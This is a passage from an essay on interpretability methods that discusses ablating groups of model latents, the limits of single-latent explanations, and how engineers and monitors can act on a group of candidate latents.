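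Removing a capability is harder still, because any remaining latent may be enough to produce it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) tried to suppress a behavior that a model had learned from training examples that warned against it. Holding four latents at zero while the model ran left the behavior at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the latents held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The study concludes that other circuits compensated. But the four latents may not have been the right ones, since the researcher chose them for their high activation and amplifying them had no significant effect either. A failed joint ablation can't show whether other circuits compensated or the wrong latents were chosen.

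Claims about mechanism need the most care. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the unit of explanation, such as a single latent, as a hypothesis to test. It describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so it would have been wrong to name one half as the place that holds the plan.

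Even a joint effect doesn't show what a group does. A and B might pass later layers the information that the customer has a complaint, or they might only make the reply more formal, with apologies as a side effect. Hu and colleagues suggest distinguishing these possibilities by predicting which later quantities should change after an ablation and which should stay the same.

### The objection that a group is too vague to act on

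An engineer who needs something to switch off can act on "A or B" by ablating both, and the report already gives the effect of doing so, a drop of 1.4. If they acted on the poor statement and ablated only A, the drop would be 0.2.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when either latent fires. In the earlier collection of 1,000 messages, A fires on 200 and at least one of the two fires on 208, so watching both adds only eight alarms. Those eight would be false alarms if the model uses only A's direction, but if it uses either direction, they are apologies that a monitor on A alone would miss.

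Someone who needs to know which latent matters can use the group to decide what to test next. They can write messages that activate only A or only B, or collect about 700 more ordinary messages.

The objection is stronger for large groups. A group of 40 latents with similar weights has a value of only 1/40 in the linear program, and ablating all 40 may damage unrelated abilities. The report should then say that the data do not show which latents produce the effect, and give the loss in performance on other tasks alongside the joint effect.
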